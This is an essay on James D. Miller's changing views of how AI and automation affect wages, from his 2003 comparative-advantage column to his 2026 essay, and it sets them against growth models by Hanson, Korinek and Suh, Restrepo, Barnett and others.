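# James D. Miller on Jobs and Wages before and during a Singularity

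## Who James D. Miller is and the economics his argument uses

James D. Miller is an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts who has written since 2003 about how capable machines would affect wages and the demand for human labor. In the early 2000s he argued that robots might lower wages but would leave people employable, but by 2026 he was arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) will end most paid work. Both arguments use a few economic ideas, most of them taught in first-year courses, and are difficult to judge without them.

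In his CV, Miller lists a master's degree in economics from Yale (1989), a law degree from Stanford (1992) and a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago (1997). He has taught at Smith College since 1996. His early articles applied economic theory to legal questions, such as how lotteries could widen the range of settlements available in a lawsuit. He then wrote *Game Theory at Work* (2003) and a textbook, *Principles of Microeconomics* (2008), before turning to the future of intelligence in *Singularity Rising* (2012). His Smith College faculty page, *James Miller*, lists his fields as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology, and mentions his podcast, *Future Strategist*. He also teaches a course on the economics of future technology that, by his description, covers "reasons to be pessimistic about AI". To judge by their titles, none of the academic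 articles in his CV measures employment or wages, so he comes to the subject as a theorist rather than a labor economist.

The word "Singularity" has several meanings. In *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation*, an interview for the AI research and media company Emerj, Miller defined it as a period in which "an increase in human or machine intelligence radically changes civilization", and added that "maybe it brings utopia, maybe it destroys us". His definition covers smarter people as well as smarter machines, so a Singularity in Miller's sense need not involve automation, and nothing about jobs follows from it directly. Any claim about wages during a Singularity needs further premises about what the machines can do and what they cost.

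### The texts on work and wages

Miller has written or spoken about work and wages in the following places, in order of date:

- August 2003: "Robot Economics", a column for the website Tech Central Station. Econlib (2003) summarized it as an argument from comparative advantage, a principle of trade theory, that robots cannot replace humans completely.
- March 2004: a quotation in *U.S. News*, which survives in Robotic Nation's *Robots in the factory* (2004). Automation might depress workers' wages, "but it shouldn't ever leave them unemployable".
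- October 2012: *Singularity Rising*, which includes a scenario of very low wages.
- From 2013: interviews. Danaylov (2013), in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, picked out the book's idea of "honorable unemployment". The Emerj interview is undated, but a remark about Elon Musk's then recent investment in safe AI suggests about 2015.
- 2023: a book chapter, Miller (2023), in *Expecting the Future*, on how beliefs about future AI could change what people do now.
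- 2026: "No Humans Need Apply", an essay about, in the words of Miller, in *James Miller's Shortform*, "why AI is going to destroy most jobs".

The blog post that preserves the 2004 quotation gives only the speaker's surname, so identifying him as James D. Miller is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because the argument fits the column from seven months earlier, and Miller published two columns on outsourcing, a closely related worry, in the same month as the quotation.

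These texts use different kinds of argument, which can fail in different ways. In the column and the quotation, Miller deduces from premises about costs and prices that people will still find paid work. A reader can check this reasoning without data, but the conclusion depends on the premises being true. The book's low-wage future is a scenario, which can show that an outcome is coherent but not, by itself, that it is likely. The 2023 chapter makes conditional claims. Young people may invest less in education if they believe that AI will make their skills obsolete before they reach middle age, and people may save less if they expect either great wealth or catastrophe. The 2026 essay combines an analogy with a forecast, which has the advantage that later events can refute it.

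None of these is a statistical study. When Miller appeals to a trend, he treats it as common knowledge. He told Emerj, for instance, that over the past fifty years the labor market had come to value high skill more and strength and hard work alone less. Many labor economists would accept something like this for the United States, but the evidence comes from their measurements, not his.

### The provenance of the 2026 essay

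Miller submitted the essay to LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI where he has written since its beginning, and the site's software rejected it because of how he had written it rather than its argument. LessWrong requires authors to put the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into specially labeled blocks. The rule covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. It exempts light editing, as well as facts and arguments that a person found with an LLM's help and then put into his or her own words. The moderators reason that readers treat an essay as testimony and want to be able to ask the author why he believes a sentence, which he can't properly answer if he never quite held the belief. Along with the rule, they announced that automatic rejection,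 until then mainly a filter for newcomers, would also apply to established members, and at a lower threshold.

Miller acknowledged using AI but wrote that he had also spent considerable time on the piece, and that an earlier article he wrote with AI help, published that January, had been well received on the site. The essay carried a disclosure. He wrote that if he could not use AI productively to improve it, this "would undermine either my argument or my claim to expertise". This reasoning has some merit, since an author who predicts that AI will do most mental work is in an odd position if he finds it useless for his own, but it does not address the moderators' point about testimony.

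It is hard to say how much of the wording is Miller's. He posted a description of his working method, in which he starts from a core claim, uses the system to find objections and examples, asks for rewrites of particular passages, and throws out whatever fails his standards. But he had asked ChatGPT to write that description, so it is weak evidence of who did what. He clearly endorses the thesis, though. He tried to resubmit the text in a labeled block, and when the software treated it as a duplicate, he said he would change the title and try again. "Past Automation Replaced Jobs. AI Will Replace Workers." appears just above those remarks in his list of posts, which runs from newest to oldest. It is very probably the same essay under a new title. If so, it is the published version and the one to prefer wherever the two differ.

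### What sets a wage

In the standard theory an employer decides whether to hire one more worker by comparing the wage with the value of what that worker would add to output. Suppose a furniture workshop has nine carpenters, and a tenth would let it sell three more chairs a week, worth $300 each after the cost of the wood. The owner gains by hiring the tenth carpenter at any wage below $900 a week and loses at any wage above it. If the going wage were $600, a rival workshop could profit by offering $650, another by offering $700, and competition among employers would pull the wage up toward $900. Economists write the result as

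W = P × MPL

where W is the wage, P is the price of the good, and MPL, the marginal product of labor, is the number of extra units that one more worker makes possible. Neither the carpenter's effort nor the usefulness of carpentry as a whole enters into it. An eleventh carpenter would have to share tools with the other ten and would add less than the tenth did, which is why a larger number of people looking for the same work brings the wage down.

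A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. The same machine can be a substitute for one worker and a complement for another. For example, a saw that cuts wood unattended is a substitute for the carpenter who used to do the cutting, but a complement for the carpenter who assembles the pieces into chairs, because she no longer waits for parts and finishes more chairs in a day.

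Robots that raise output per worker can look like complements to labor even when they substitute for new hires. The 2004 *U.S. News* article described Allied-Locke, a firm that bought four used robots for $40,000 and later added seven more. According to the extract in Robotic Nation, the robots let the firm produce more with the same number of workers and so avoid new hiring. The wage depends on what one more worker would add, and a firm that has stopped hiring evidently values that at less than the cost of a new employee.

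Such applicants may not be unemployed in any lasting sense. LessWrong's *Technological Unemployment* defines the term as businesses replacing workers with automated systems and the displaced workers being unable to find new jobs. If the workers do find new jobs, the replacement is ordinary economic change, so a worker who loses a $900 job and finds one at $300 is not technologically unemployed. Miller reasoned in 2004 that if robots displace enough workers, supply and demand will push wages down until it is no longer cheaper to replace people. On this view, employment survives because wages fall, though the argument by itself sets no limit on how far they could fall.

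### Automation as a change in tasks

Many economists now study automation using a framework developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which analyzes work by task rather than by job. Production requires a range of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This has a displacement effect, because each unit of output requires less human work. It also has a productivity effect, because the product becomes cheaper. Customers then buy more of it or have money left to spend on other things, which raises demand for labor in the tasks people still do. A reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

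A piece of accounting shows how these effects combine. If Y is total output, L the number of workers and s the labor share (the part of income paid for work), then the average wage is

W = s × (Y / L)

In the simplest version of the model, s is the share of tasks, weighted by spending, that people perform. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and s is 0.6, so the average wage is $60,000. Automation then takes over enough tasks to reduce s to 0.5. If output per worker rises to $130,000, the wage rises to $65,000, even though labor receives a smaller share of the total. If output per worker rises only to $110,000, the wage falls to $55,000. The break-even point is $120,000. A machine that is barely better than the people it replaces is therefore more likely to lower wages than one that is much better, provided that enough tasks remain for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the barely better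 machines "so-so" technologies.

The furniture workshop can illustrate the whole sequence. Suppose a chair takes ten hours of labor at $20 an hour, six for cutting and four for assembly, and the wood is free. The price is $200, and the workshop sells 100 chairs a week and pays for 1,000 hours of labor. Now a machine does the cutting for $30 a chair. The price falls to $110 and sales rise to 130 chairs, but assembling them takes only 520 hours. Because the machine can cut any shape, the workshop also starts offering made-to-measure chairs, and customers pay $1,600 for the additional 80 hours of measuring and drawing. The workshop still pays for 400 fewer hours a week than before, which is $8,000 less in wages.

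Customers used to spend $20,000 a week on chairs and now spend $15,900, which leaves them $4,100. The machine's owners receive $3,900, bringing the total to $8,000. If both groups spend all of it on things that people make at $20 an hour, the 400 lost hours of work are replaced elsewhere in the economy. The town then has more chairs than before, plus whatever those 400 hours produce.

Miller used the same reasoning in the Emerj interview, arguing that robots that do manual work far more cheaply leave consumers with more to spend, and that this spending creates jobs. He connected it with the "broken window fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a broken window adds to the total amount of work. The money that pays the glazier would otherwise have been spent elsewhere, such as at a restaurant. A machine that cuts wood more cheaply has the opposite effect of the broken window, because it frees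 money for other spending.

The example leaves out that the displaced cutter may be unable to do the new work or may live in the wrong town, and that the adjustment could take years. Workers who stay in an occupation don't all fare alike either. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish between automating an occupation's expert tasks and automating its inexpert ones. Automating the inexpert tasks leaves work that demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. Automating the expert tasks leaves work that more people can do, and pay tends to fall even where employment grows. Wages and employment can therefore move in opposite directions, so the number of jobs alone is a poor guide to how workers are doing.

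The record on new tasks is encouraging. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that six in ten American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had emerged since 1940. Some economists expect AI to continue the pattern. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, in a passage in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), grant that AI will substitute for experts in some cases. They think it will more often work better as a complement, for example by reading months of a patient's vital signs for a clinician who then makes the decision.

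The workshop example holds only if people remain the cheaper way to do some of the tasks that customers want done. Epoch AI, a research organization, challenges this condition in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. It accepts that two centuries of automation brought higher average wages and no persistent mass unemployment. It then considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can functionally substitute for human workers in all labor tasks, including physical ones and any new ones that arise. With such technology, the $8,000 might buy goods that machines make, and the 400 hours might not return. Miller argued in 2003 that even then it must remain profitable for people to make something.

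## Does comparative advantage protect workers from machines?

Miller's 2003 column, "Robot Economics", uses an economy with only two goods, wine and cake. In the passage that Econlib quoted, robots begin manufacturing on a large scale. If they make only cake, cake might become so cheap that one bottle of wine trades for 1,000 cakes, and people can profitably make wine. If they produce "oceans of wine" instead, cake becomes valuable and people can profitably bake it. Miller concluded that it must always be profitable for people to make at least one of the two goods.

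The reasoning depends on relative prices, because wine and cake can't both be cheap in terms of each other. Suppose a woman with a vineyard and an oven can make either one bottle of wine or two cakes in a day. Her opportunity cost of a bottle, meaning what she gives up to make it, is two cakes. If the robots drive the price to 1,000 cakes a bottle, she can make a bottle and trade it for 1,000 cakes instead of baking two. If they drive it to 1,000 bottles a cake, she can bake two cakes and trade them for 2,000 bottles instead of making one. She gains nothing from trade only if the price is exactly two cakes a bottle, and even then she is no worse off.

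The robots have an absolute advantage in a good if they can make it in less time or at lower cost than she can, and they may well have that advantage in both goods. They have a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of the other good to make it than she does. They can't have a comparative advantage in both, because whoever gives up less cake for a bottle of wine must give up more wine for a cake. David Ricardo formalized the idea in 1817, and economists use it mainly to explain why a poor country gains from trading with a rich one that is better at everything.

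If the woman can make c cakes or b bottles of wine a day, and a bottle sells for p cakes, her daily income measured in cakes is the larger of c and p × b. This is at least c whatever p is, so in theory her income can't fall below what she could produce for herself. It could still be lower than before the robots came, when she may have been selling wine to people who now get it from machines. The theory also assumes that she has the use of a vineyard and an oven.

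### The objections of 2003 and 2004

Peter Gallagher, a reader of Econlib, called the example silly because the robots seem able to expand production of either good at will. If making more cake never forces them to make less wine, they have no opportunity cost, and comparative advantage doesn't apply to them. He added that robots that don't want wine would never buy it. Later the same day he apologized to Miller and withdrew much of this. If the robots' time is limited, he wrote, more cake does mean less wine, whether or not the robots care, and people with access to the robots' output become richer because they can get more in exchange for their own products. His revised argument depends on robot time being limited, an assumption economists have argued about ever since.

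In 2004 Miller conceded to *U.S. News* that automation might lower wages, but said it should not leave people "unemployable". Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, had predicted massive unemployment from robots and replied on his blog, Robotic Nation. He pointed out that the four used robots in the magazine's example cost $40,000, could work 168 hours a week to a person's 40, and needed no health insurance or vacations. He also expected robot prices to keep falling. Brain concluded that no human could compete with a robot on wages, whatever happened to supply and demand.

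A rough calculation supports Brain on the scale of the problem. If each $10,000 robot ran continuously for five years, its purchase price would come to about 23 cents an hour, before electricity, repairs and programming. A person who did the same work at the same speed would have to accept a wage not far above that. Brain did not refute Miller's literal claim, since a person who can get work at 20 cents an hour is not "unemployable." But he did show that a person can be employable and still unable to live on the pay.

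The next day Brain offered further evidence in *Robots on the farm* (2004), which quotes a *New York Times* article on American growers who were replacing hand pickers with machines. "The cheap labor," said Lee Simpson, a raisin grape grower in California, "isn't cheap enough." But in the same article Galen Brown, who had led Florida's mechanical harvesting program, said that the rest of the world still picked by hand, at a fraction of American wages. This favors Miller, because people evidently remained cheaper than machines where wages were low enough. American wages had not fallen that far, perhaps because of the minimum wage or because pickers could find better-paid work, and a picker who takes such work has not become unemployable.

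### Machines that can be copied

Econlib had invited its readers to replace the robots in Miller's passage with "cheap Asian labor" and ask whether the analysis changed. Martin Ford, who had written a book on automation, gave a reason to think it does in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009). He argued that manufacturers can replicate machines on demand, which nobody can do with people or countries. A brain surgeon who is also an excellent cook still hires a worse cook, because cooking would take time away from surgery. But if she built a machine far better than anyone at both jobs, she could have it copied until no cook or surgeon had work. Likewise, oxen might still have a place on farms if tractors were scarce, but a farmer can always buy another tractor.

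Miller answered in the comments. The wage of a person who does a job that a machine could do, he wrote, depends on how much time the person saves the machine and on the value of the machine. This can be written as

w = t × v

where w is the hourly wage, t is the machine time that an hour of human work saves, and v is the price of that machine time. As machines improve, t falls but v rises, so in Miller's view nobody can tell in advance which way wages will go. He thought that in a world of hyper-productive robots a person could buy a great deal by working 1,000 hours at a task that saved a robot 10 seconds.

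For that to pay the equivalent of even $10 an hour, 10 seconds of robot time would have to be worth $10,000, or $3.6 million an hour. Another commenter estimated that an hour of a fast industrial robot's time cost at most $3, which makes 10 seconds worth less than a cent. Miller could fairly object that the robots of 2009 were not hyper-productive. Ford's point about copying is harder to answer, because it applies directly to v. If owners can have another machine built whenever its time sells for more than it costs, competition will keep the price of machine time near that cost, however much the machine produces. The same commenters also mentioned the costs of recruiting, supervising and checking people, which could make an employer refuse a worker who offered to work for free.

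The exchange opens with an unsigned comment that is probably also Miller's, since he carries on the discussion it begins. The comment calls Ford's position mathematically impossible, except when people need a limited factor of production, such as land, to make goods and do not own it. If Miller wrote the comment, he knew of this exception 17 years before he built an argument on it.

*Singularity Rising* came out three years after the exchange. Robin Hanson, an economist whose ideas the book discusses, reviewed it in *Miller's Singularity Rising*. He says chapter 13 deals with emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, and mostly with what they would imply for humans. This description is not enough to attribute an argument from comparative advantage to the book.

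### The doughnut example

In his 2026 essay, Miller used a similar example to reach a different conclusion. In the example, advanced robots run Antarctica and can make a doughnut in one second and a gravity controller in 60 seconds. People need 60 seconds to make a doughnut and can't make gravity controllers at all. The robots have an absolute advantage in both goods, but they give up a sixtieth of a gravity controller for each doughnut they make. People give up none, so they have a comparative advantage in doughnuts.

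Suppose people give the robots 100 doughnuts for one controller. The robots spend 60 seconds making the controller instead of 100 seconds making doughnuts, so they save 40 seconds. The people work for 100 minutes and get something they could never have built. The robots would gain from trading a controller for anything more than 60 doughnuts, so even if the people bargained perfectly, an hour of their work could get them at most one controller.

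Miller does not calculate a wage from these figures, but it is easy to do. A person takes an hour to make the 60 doughnuts that a robot can make in a minute. If robot time costs $6 an hour, that minute costs 10 cents, so the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. At Miller's price of 100 doughnuts per controller, an hour's work buys six tenths of a controller, which is worth six cents. For the person to earn $15 an hour, robot time would have to cost at least $900 an hour. Comparative advantage determines which job the person does, but the pay depends on how much faster the robots are at that job and on the price of their time.

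Better robots could raise or lower this wage, as Miller had argued in 2009. If they learned to make a controller in 30 seconds, an hour of human work could buy two controllers instead of one. If they instead learned to make two doughnuts a second, that hour could buy only half a controller.

A wage of 10 cents an hour is also less bad than it sounds if everything is cheap. With robot time at $6 an hour, a doughnut costs a sixth of a cent, so the worker's 10 cents would buy all 60 doughnuts she made. Miller had rightly told Ford to think of wages in terms of what they can buy. The problem is with things that robots do not make cheaper. In the Antarctica example nobody pays for flour, a fryer or rent, but a worker on 10 cents an hour who had to rent a kitchen would be bidding against the owners of robots.

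### Workers who own nothing but their labor

Miller argued in 2026 that his earlier example works only if people control what they need to produce the thing they trade. If orchard land is scarce and robots pick fruit more cheaply than people, the orchard's owner will use robots. If robots can run a doughnut factory more productively, its owner won't keep employing people out of generosity.

Suppose that fryers are scarce and that a doughnut sells for one cent more than its ingredients cost. A robot at a fryer brings in $36 an hour, of which $6 pays for the robot and $30 goes to the fryer's owner. A person at the same fryer brings in 60 cents an hour. Even if she worked for free, the owner would earn less than with the robot, and she would have to pay the owner $29.40 an hour to make up the difference. Her comparative advantage is still in doughnuts rather than gravity controllers, but it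 no longer helps her, because the fryer produces 3,540 fewer doughnuts in each hour she uses it.

None of this refutes comparative advantage. The principle is that two parties who can each produce something will both do at least as well by trading as by keeping to themselves. It doesn't apply to a person who can't produce anything by herself because she has no access to land or tools. Even when people can gain from trade, it doesn't follow that they can earn a living by working, because that also depends on how much they can produce. Miller's 2003 claim that it must always be profitable for people to make wine or cake is true only of people who own vineyards or ovens, or who can rent them for less than their output is worth.

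The 2026 argument depends on its own assumption that the missing inputs stay scarce. Miller lists land, factories, software, energy and distribution systems, but some of these could become plentiful. If robots can build fryers and factories cheaply, a worker can afford her own fryer, and the example above no longer works. But investment can't expand the supply of land without limit, and the same may be true of energy.

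Owners might also shift toward robots gradually. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post about the decline of working horses, sets out a small model of this choice. Total output is

Y = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

where L is human labor, K_h is the capital that people work with, K_r is the capital in fully automated production, and A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is. Owners move capital between the two methods until it earns the same return in both. As A_r rises, they take equipment away from people, and the wage becomes proportional to A_h × (A_h / A_r)^((1−α)/α). If 1 − α is one third, a conventional value, wages hold steady only if A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r. With A_r growing at 10% a year and A_h at 1.5%, wages would fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in roughly 25 years. People would keep their comparative advantage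 throughout.

### Where other economists disagree

The same post quotes three economic historians, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who made the optimistic case in 2015. They called it "nonsensical" to fear that computers and robots will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities, and thought that most workers would still have useful tasks. They are right about comparative advantage by definition, but a useful task may not pay enough to live on. Using the example of horses and tractors, the post argues that an owner stops keeping even a useful worker whose output is worth less than her upkeep. The historians were writing about machines whose capacities had "increased considerably", and their conclusion is reasonable if the value of people's output stays above the cost of living. Comparative advantage alone can't establish that it will.

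Noah Smith's argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026) depends on computing power being limited. In his example, an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the AI for engineering and the human for medicine yields $2,200. Using the AI for medicine yields $1,000 plus whatever the human could earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. The human keeps the job, even though the AI is five times better at it, because only the AI uses computing power.

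Smith also claims that this argument holds however abundant computing power becomes, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. This is true only if the valuable uses grow as fast as the supply. Once there is enough computing power to do all the $2,000 engineering, the next unit goes to medicine, and the human doctor's pay then depends on what that unit costs. A May 2026 Econlib article argues that the cost can't fall much further. It reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and estimates that transistors can shrink by another factor of only about 140. But that factor compares lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip rises with its square, so that number could grow nearly 20,000-fold. Smaller transistors also can't explain most of the 280-fold fall, so a limit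 on their size doesn't determine how cheap AI can get.

In the repost, Smith stressed that he had called good jobs possible rather than certain. He accepts that people and AI both need energy, and that owners of AI could bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and he favors laws to keep data centers from using too much land and energy. He and Miller agree on the economics here but differ over what governments will do. Smith also worries that comparative advantage could shift too quickly for people to adapt. If AI took over medicine for ten years and then became too valuable elsewhere, medical schools would have declined by then.

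Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues from history that labor will not become worthless. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications exposed the average worker to competition from tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people. Low-skilled workers did not end up permanently unemployed, and their incomes rose a great deal, because a person who could teach at a university gives up too much by working on an assembly line. This comparison works well for AI systems that are about as costly as people, but copies of a program don't need the food, housing and roughly twenty years of upbringing that each human competitor needed. Critics have answered that AI could make human labor nearly worthless if it were plentiful and cheaper than keeping a person alive, even if it weren't free. Tabarrok has since granted that higher wages are not guaranteed, and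 he now relies more on the claim that people and AI are imperfect substitutes.

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in January 2025, assumes the opposite, that AI can replace people in every task. Comparative advantage, he argues, is then fully compatible with wages too low to buy food. He uses the production function

Y = A × L^a × K^b

where A is technology, L is labor, including AI systems that do the work of people, and K is capital. The wage is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Take a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, leaving 0.1 for land, which is fixed. If AI multiplies the labor supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel the loss. The disagreement between Barnett and the optimists is therefore partly about whether technology will keep outrunning the scarcity of land and energy. Barnett thinks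 it might for many years but can't forever, because physics limits innovation.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, since starvation reduces the supply of labor. Barnett points out that AI would remove this floor, because machines could keep working for the cost of their energy. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These numbers are his guesses, not results from the model, and they concern only wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live on investments, government welfare or charity.

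## Wages, incomes and inequality once machines can do almost any job

Before Barnett's article, *Singularity Rising* (2012) had already included a future in which wages collapse while society grows richer. The publisher's description, which Danaylov reprinted, mentions a world in which competition from billions of cheap AIs drives human wages to almost nothing and makes investors rich. It also mentions a merger of people and machines that leaves society fantastically wealthy, and a worldwide fall in inequality as technology makes up for the harm that poverty does to people's minds. The description is marketing copy and doesn't include Miller's reasons for these outcomes. Hanson wrote in *Miller’s Singularity Rising* that Miller uses the word "dystopian" once about emulations, many of which could die of poverty or obsolescence, but never judges that future overall.

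These futures differ in who gets paid for the extra intelligence. A drug that makes a bookkeeper smarter raises her output and her wage, while an AI that does her bookkeeping raises its owner's income. If she merged with a machine, either she or someone else could gain, depending on whether she owned or rented the machine part. Smarter people would also gain little in pay if billions of AIs were already doing mental work for almost no money, so enhancement would have to come first to narrow the wage gap. In a later podcast with Razib Khan, Miller was satisfied with his predictions about computing but disappointed by the progress of human enhancement. By his account, the technology that would lead to low wages is therefore ahead of the one that would lead to a more equal future.

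### How cheap machines set the wage

The low-wage future has a precise version in a growth model from 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, A is technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor, L, is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers complement labor. While intelligent machines cost too much to be worth buying, the human wage rises in proportion to output per person, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

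Once intelligent machines are worth buying, investors buy them until a machine earns just enough to cover the cost of owning it. A person who does the same work can't charge more than the machine, so

W = (r + d) × P

where P is the price of a machine, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price is falling. The owner needs interest on the money tied up in the machine, and also needs to recover the value it loses as cheaper ones appear. If r and d are constant, the wage falls as fast as P. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which would cut wages by 29% a year.

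Suppose an emulation does one person's work and costs $1,000 a year to run, including the hardware. A human competitor can then earn at most $1,000 a year. If the cost halves every two years, that limit falls to $500 after two years, $250 after four and $125 after six.

This decline could start late and then go quickly. Miller (2008), in *Billion Dollar Bots*, imagined a group spending $300 million on rented computing power to create the first emulation, which might need 1,000 hours and run at a tenth of human speed. The money would buy 100 hours of human thought at $3 million an hour. If the cost then halved every two years, it would reach $30 an hour after about 33 years, and for most of that time emulations would hardly affect anyone's pay. It would fall to $3.75 only six years later.

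The emulations wouldn't be well paid either. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same online debate as Miller, pointed out that they would earn near-subsistence wages if producers kept copying them until another copy added no more value than it cost. Such a wage would cover little more than the rent on an emulation's hardware.

This model combines low wages with very fast growth. With values that Hanson considered conservative, world output grows by 4.3% a year before intelligent machines and by 45% a year after them, when it doubles every 18 months. He noted that income per person could therefore rise rapidly if humans kept a constant share of the capital.

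Keeping that share is difficult because an investor must reinvest a large part of the returns. Suppose two people each earn $50,000 a year when machines begin to compete for their jobs, and one of them also gets $5,000 a year from investments. Six years later, both earn $6,250 from their jobs. If the investor reinvested enough for her holdings to grow as fast as the economy, they now bring in $80,000 a year. If she spent all the returns and the interest rate did not change, they still bring in $5,000.

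### Whether full automation has to lower wages

In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines eventually take any job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages can also collapse while there are still some tasks that only people can do. They divide work into small tasks that require different amounts of computing power to automate, and assume that machines take over the simplest tasks first. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one holds back output.

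Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, ten workers and 90 machines, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those gets slightly more than one machine, while the ten workers cover the other 20 with half a worker per task. Labor is scarce, so a worker earns more than a machine. If machines can do 95 tasks, the remaining five don't require all ten workers. Some workers have to move to automated tasks, and competition brings every worker's wage down to what a machine earns. If investors then add 200 machines, each automated task gets about three machines, while each human task has only two workers. Labor becomes scarce again, and wages recover.

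Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If human work includes enough tasks of ever greater complexity, wages can rise forever. If that complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, and in both cases output grew far faster than before while wages collapsed. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), an overview of the same work, reports growth of 18% a year and a dramatic fall in the labor share in one of these simulations. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse and later recover, though the recovery may come too late to help a worker in her fifties.

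Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about the labor share. He assumes that AI can do any task with a finite amount of computing power and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, without which the economy could still keep growing. His possible examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts and academic economics. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and the wage of a person who competes with them settles at

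W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replicate her work and A is the output that a unit of computing power produces. This is essentially the formula Miller used against Ford in 2009, with computing power in place of machine time. A better program for one job can still lower pay in that job, but one that halves the computing power needed for every task leaves wages unchanged, because each unit of computing power then produces twice as much.

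Restrepo concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop growing with the economy, so the labor share falls toward zero, though this might take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second, so computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them. These figures are rough, and better software could reduce the number of operations needed to do a person's job.

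Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as meaning that most human work isn't important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in his model people keep such work by doing it for less than A × C, the cost of the computing power that could do it instead.

Hanson and Restrepo both let machines replace people, yet wages fall in Hanson's model and level off in Restrepo's. Most of the difference comes from returns to scale. Restrepo assumes that doubling both labor and computing power doubles output. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, as would happen if land or minerals were scarce. Philip Trammell shows how much this assumption matters in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. In one of his examples, output is the square root of the total work that people and robots do. A single worker produces one unit, and her marginal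 product is 0.5. If 99 equally productive robots join her, output rises to 10 but her marginal product falls to 0.05. If output had risen in proportion to the number of workers and robots, her marginal product would not have changed.

Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. But an economy that doubles every 18 months won't stay near present conditions for long. Korinek and Suh found that the economy stagnates and wages collapse when a scarce input can't be reproduced, and Barnett reached a similar conclusion. Korinek and Suh also tried to show by calculation that wages would settle at a low level, but Trammell objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold fixed. So economic theory can explain why a worker might earn no more than a machine, but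 it doesn't determine how much a machine will earn.

### Jobs kept by preference or law

All of this changes if customers insist on people for some services. In one of Hanson's variations, workers in jobs that only humans can do receive 5% of output, compared with the 25% labor received before. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with it. Total pay would return to its old level once output had grown fivefold, which would take a little over five years. Korinek and Suh likewise found that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing after machines became able to do everything.

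In his 2026 essay, Miller expects people's preference for human workers to protect few of those workers, and probably not for long. He argues that once AI does the work well and far more cheaply, most people will stop paying extra for a human, just as almost nobody wants a rickshaw driver when cars are available. He adds that young people will avoid professions with no future, so patients who want a human doctor may not find one.

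The rickshaw comparison works for services where the customer only wants the result. It is less convincing for priests, because a believer may not regard a machine as a priest. A shortage of human doctors would raise the pay of those who remained, so that part of the argument is about the number of jobs rather than the wage. Hanson's variation depends on the share of spending that goes to human services. Even a small share would be a lot of money in a very rich economy, but nobody knows whether people would keep spending it on human services as the alternatives got cheaper.

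Governments could also require human workers through licensing, staffing rules and liability law. Miller thinks this works best in sheltered domestic markets. If American carmakers had to employ more people than their foreign rivals, foreign buyers would choose the rivals' cheaper cars. The rules would also become hard to enforce at home, since a family whose household robot can fix a leak is unlikely to wait for a plumber. He also warns that a country that widely blocked automation would become poorer and militarily weaker than its rivals. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation can bring workers significant gains, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

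### Living without a wage

Miller has never regarded the end of work as bad in itself. In the Emerj interview, which Miller's résumé dates to November 2015, he said the "key mistake" was to think that having no work is bad for people. He thought being able to choose whether to work would be a great outcome. Danaylov gave "honorable unemployment" as an example of what made the book's future more utopian than Hanson's, but did not define the phrase. It seems to mean a society in which people feel no shame about living without a job. That would deal with the loss of status, but people can choose not to work only if they have another income.

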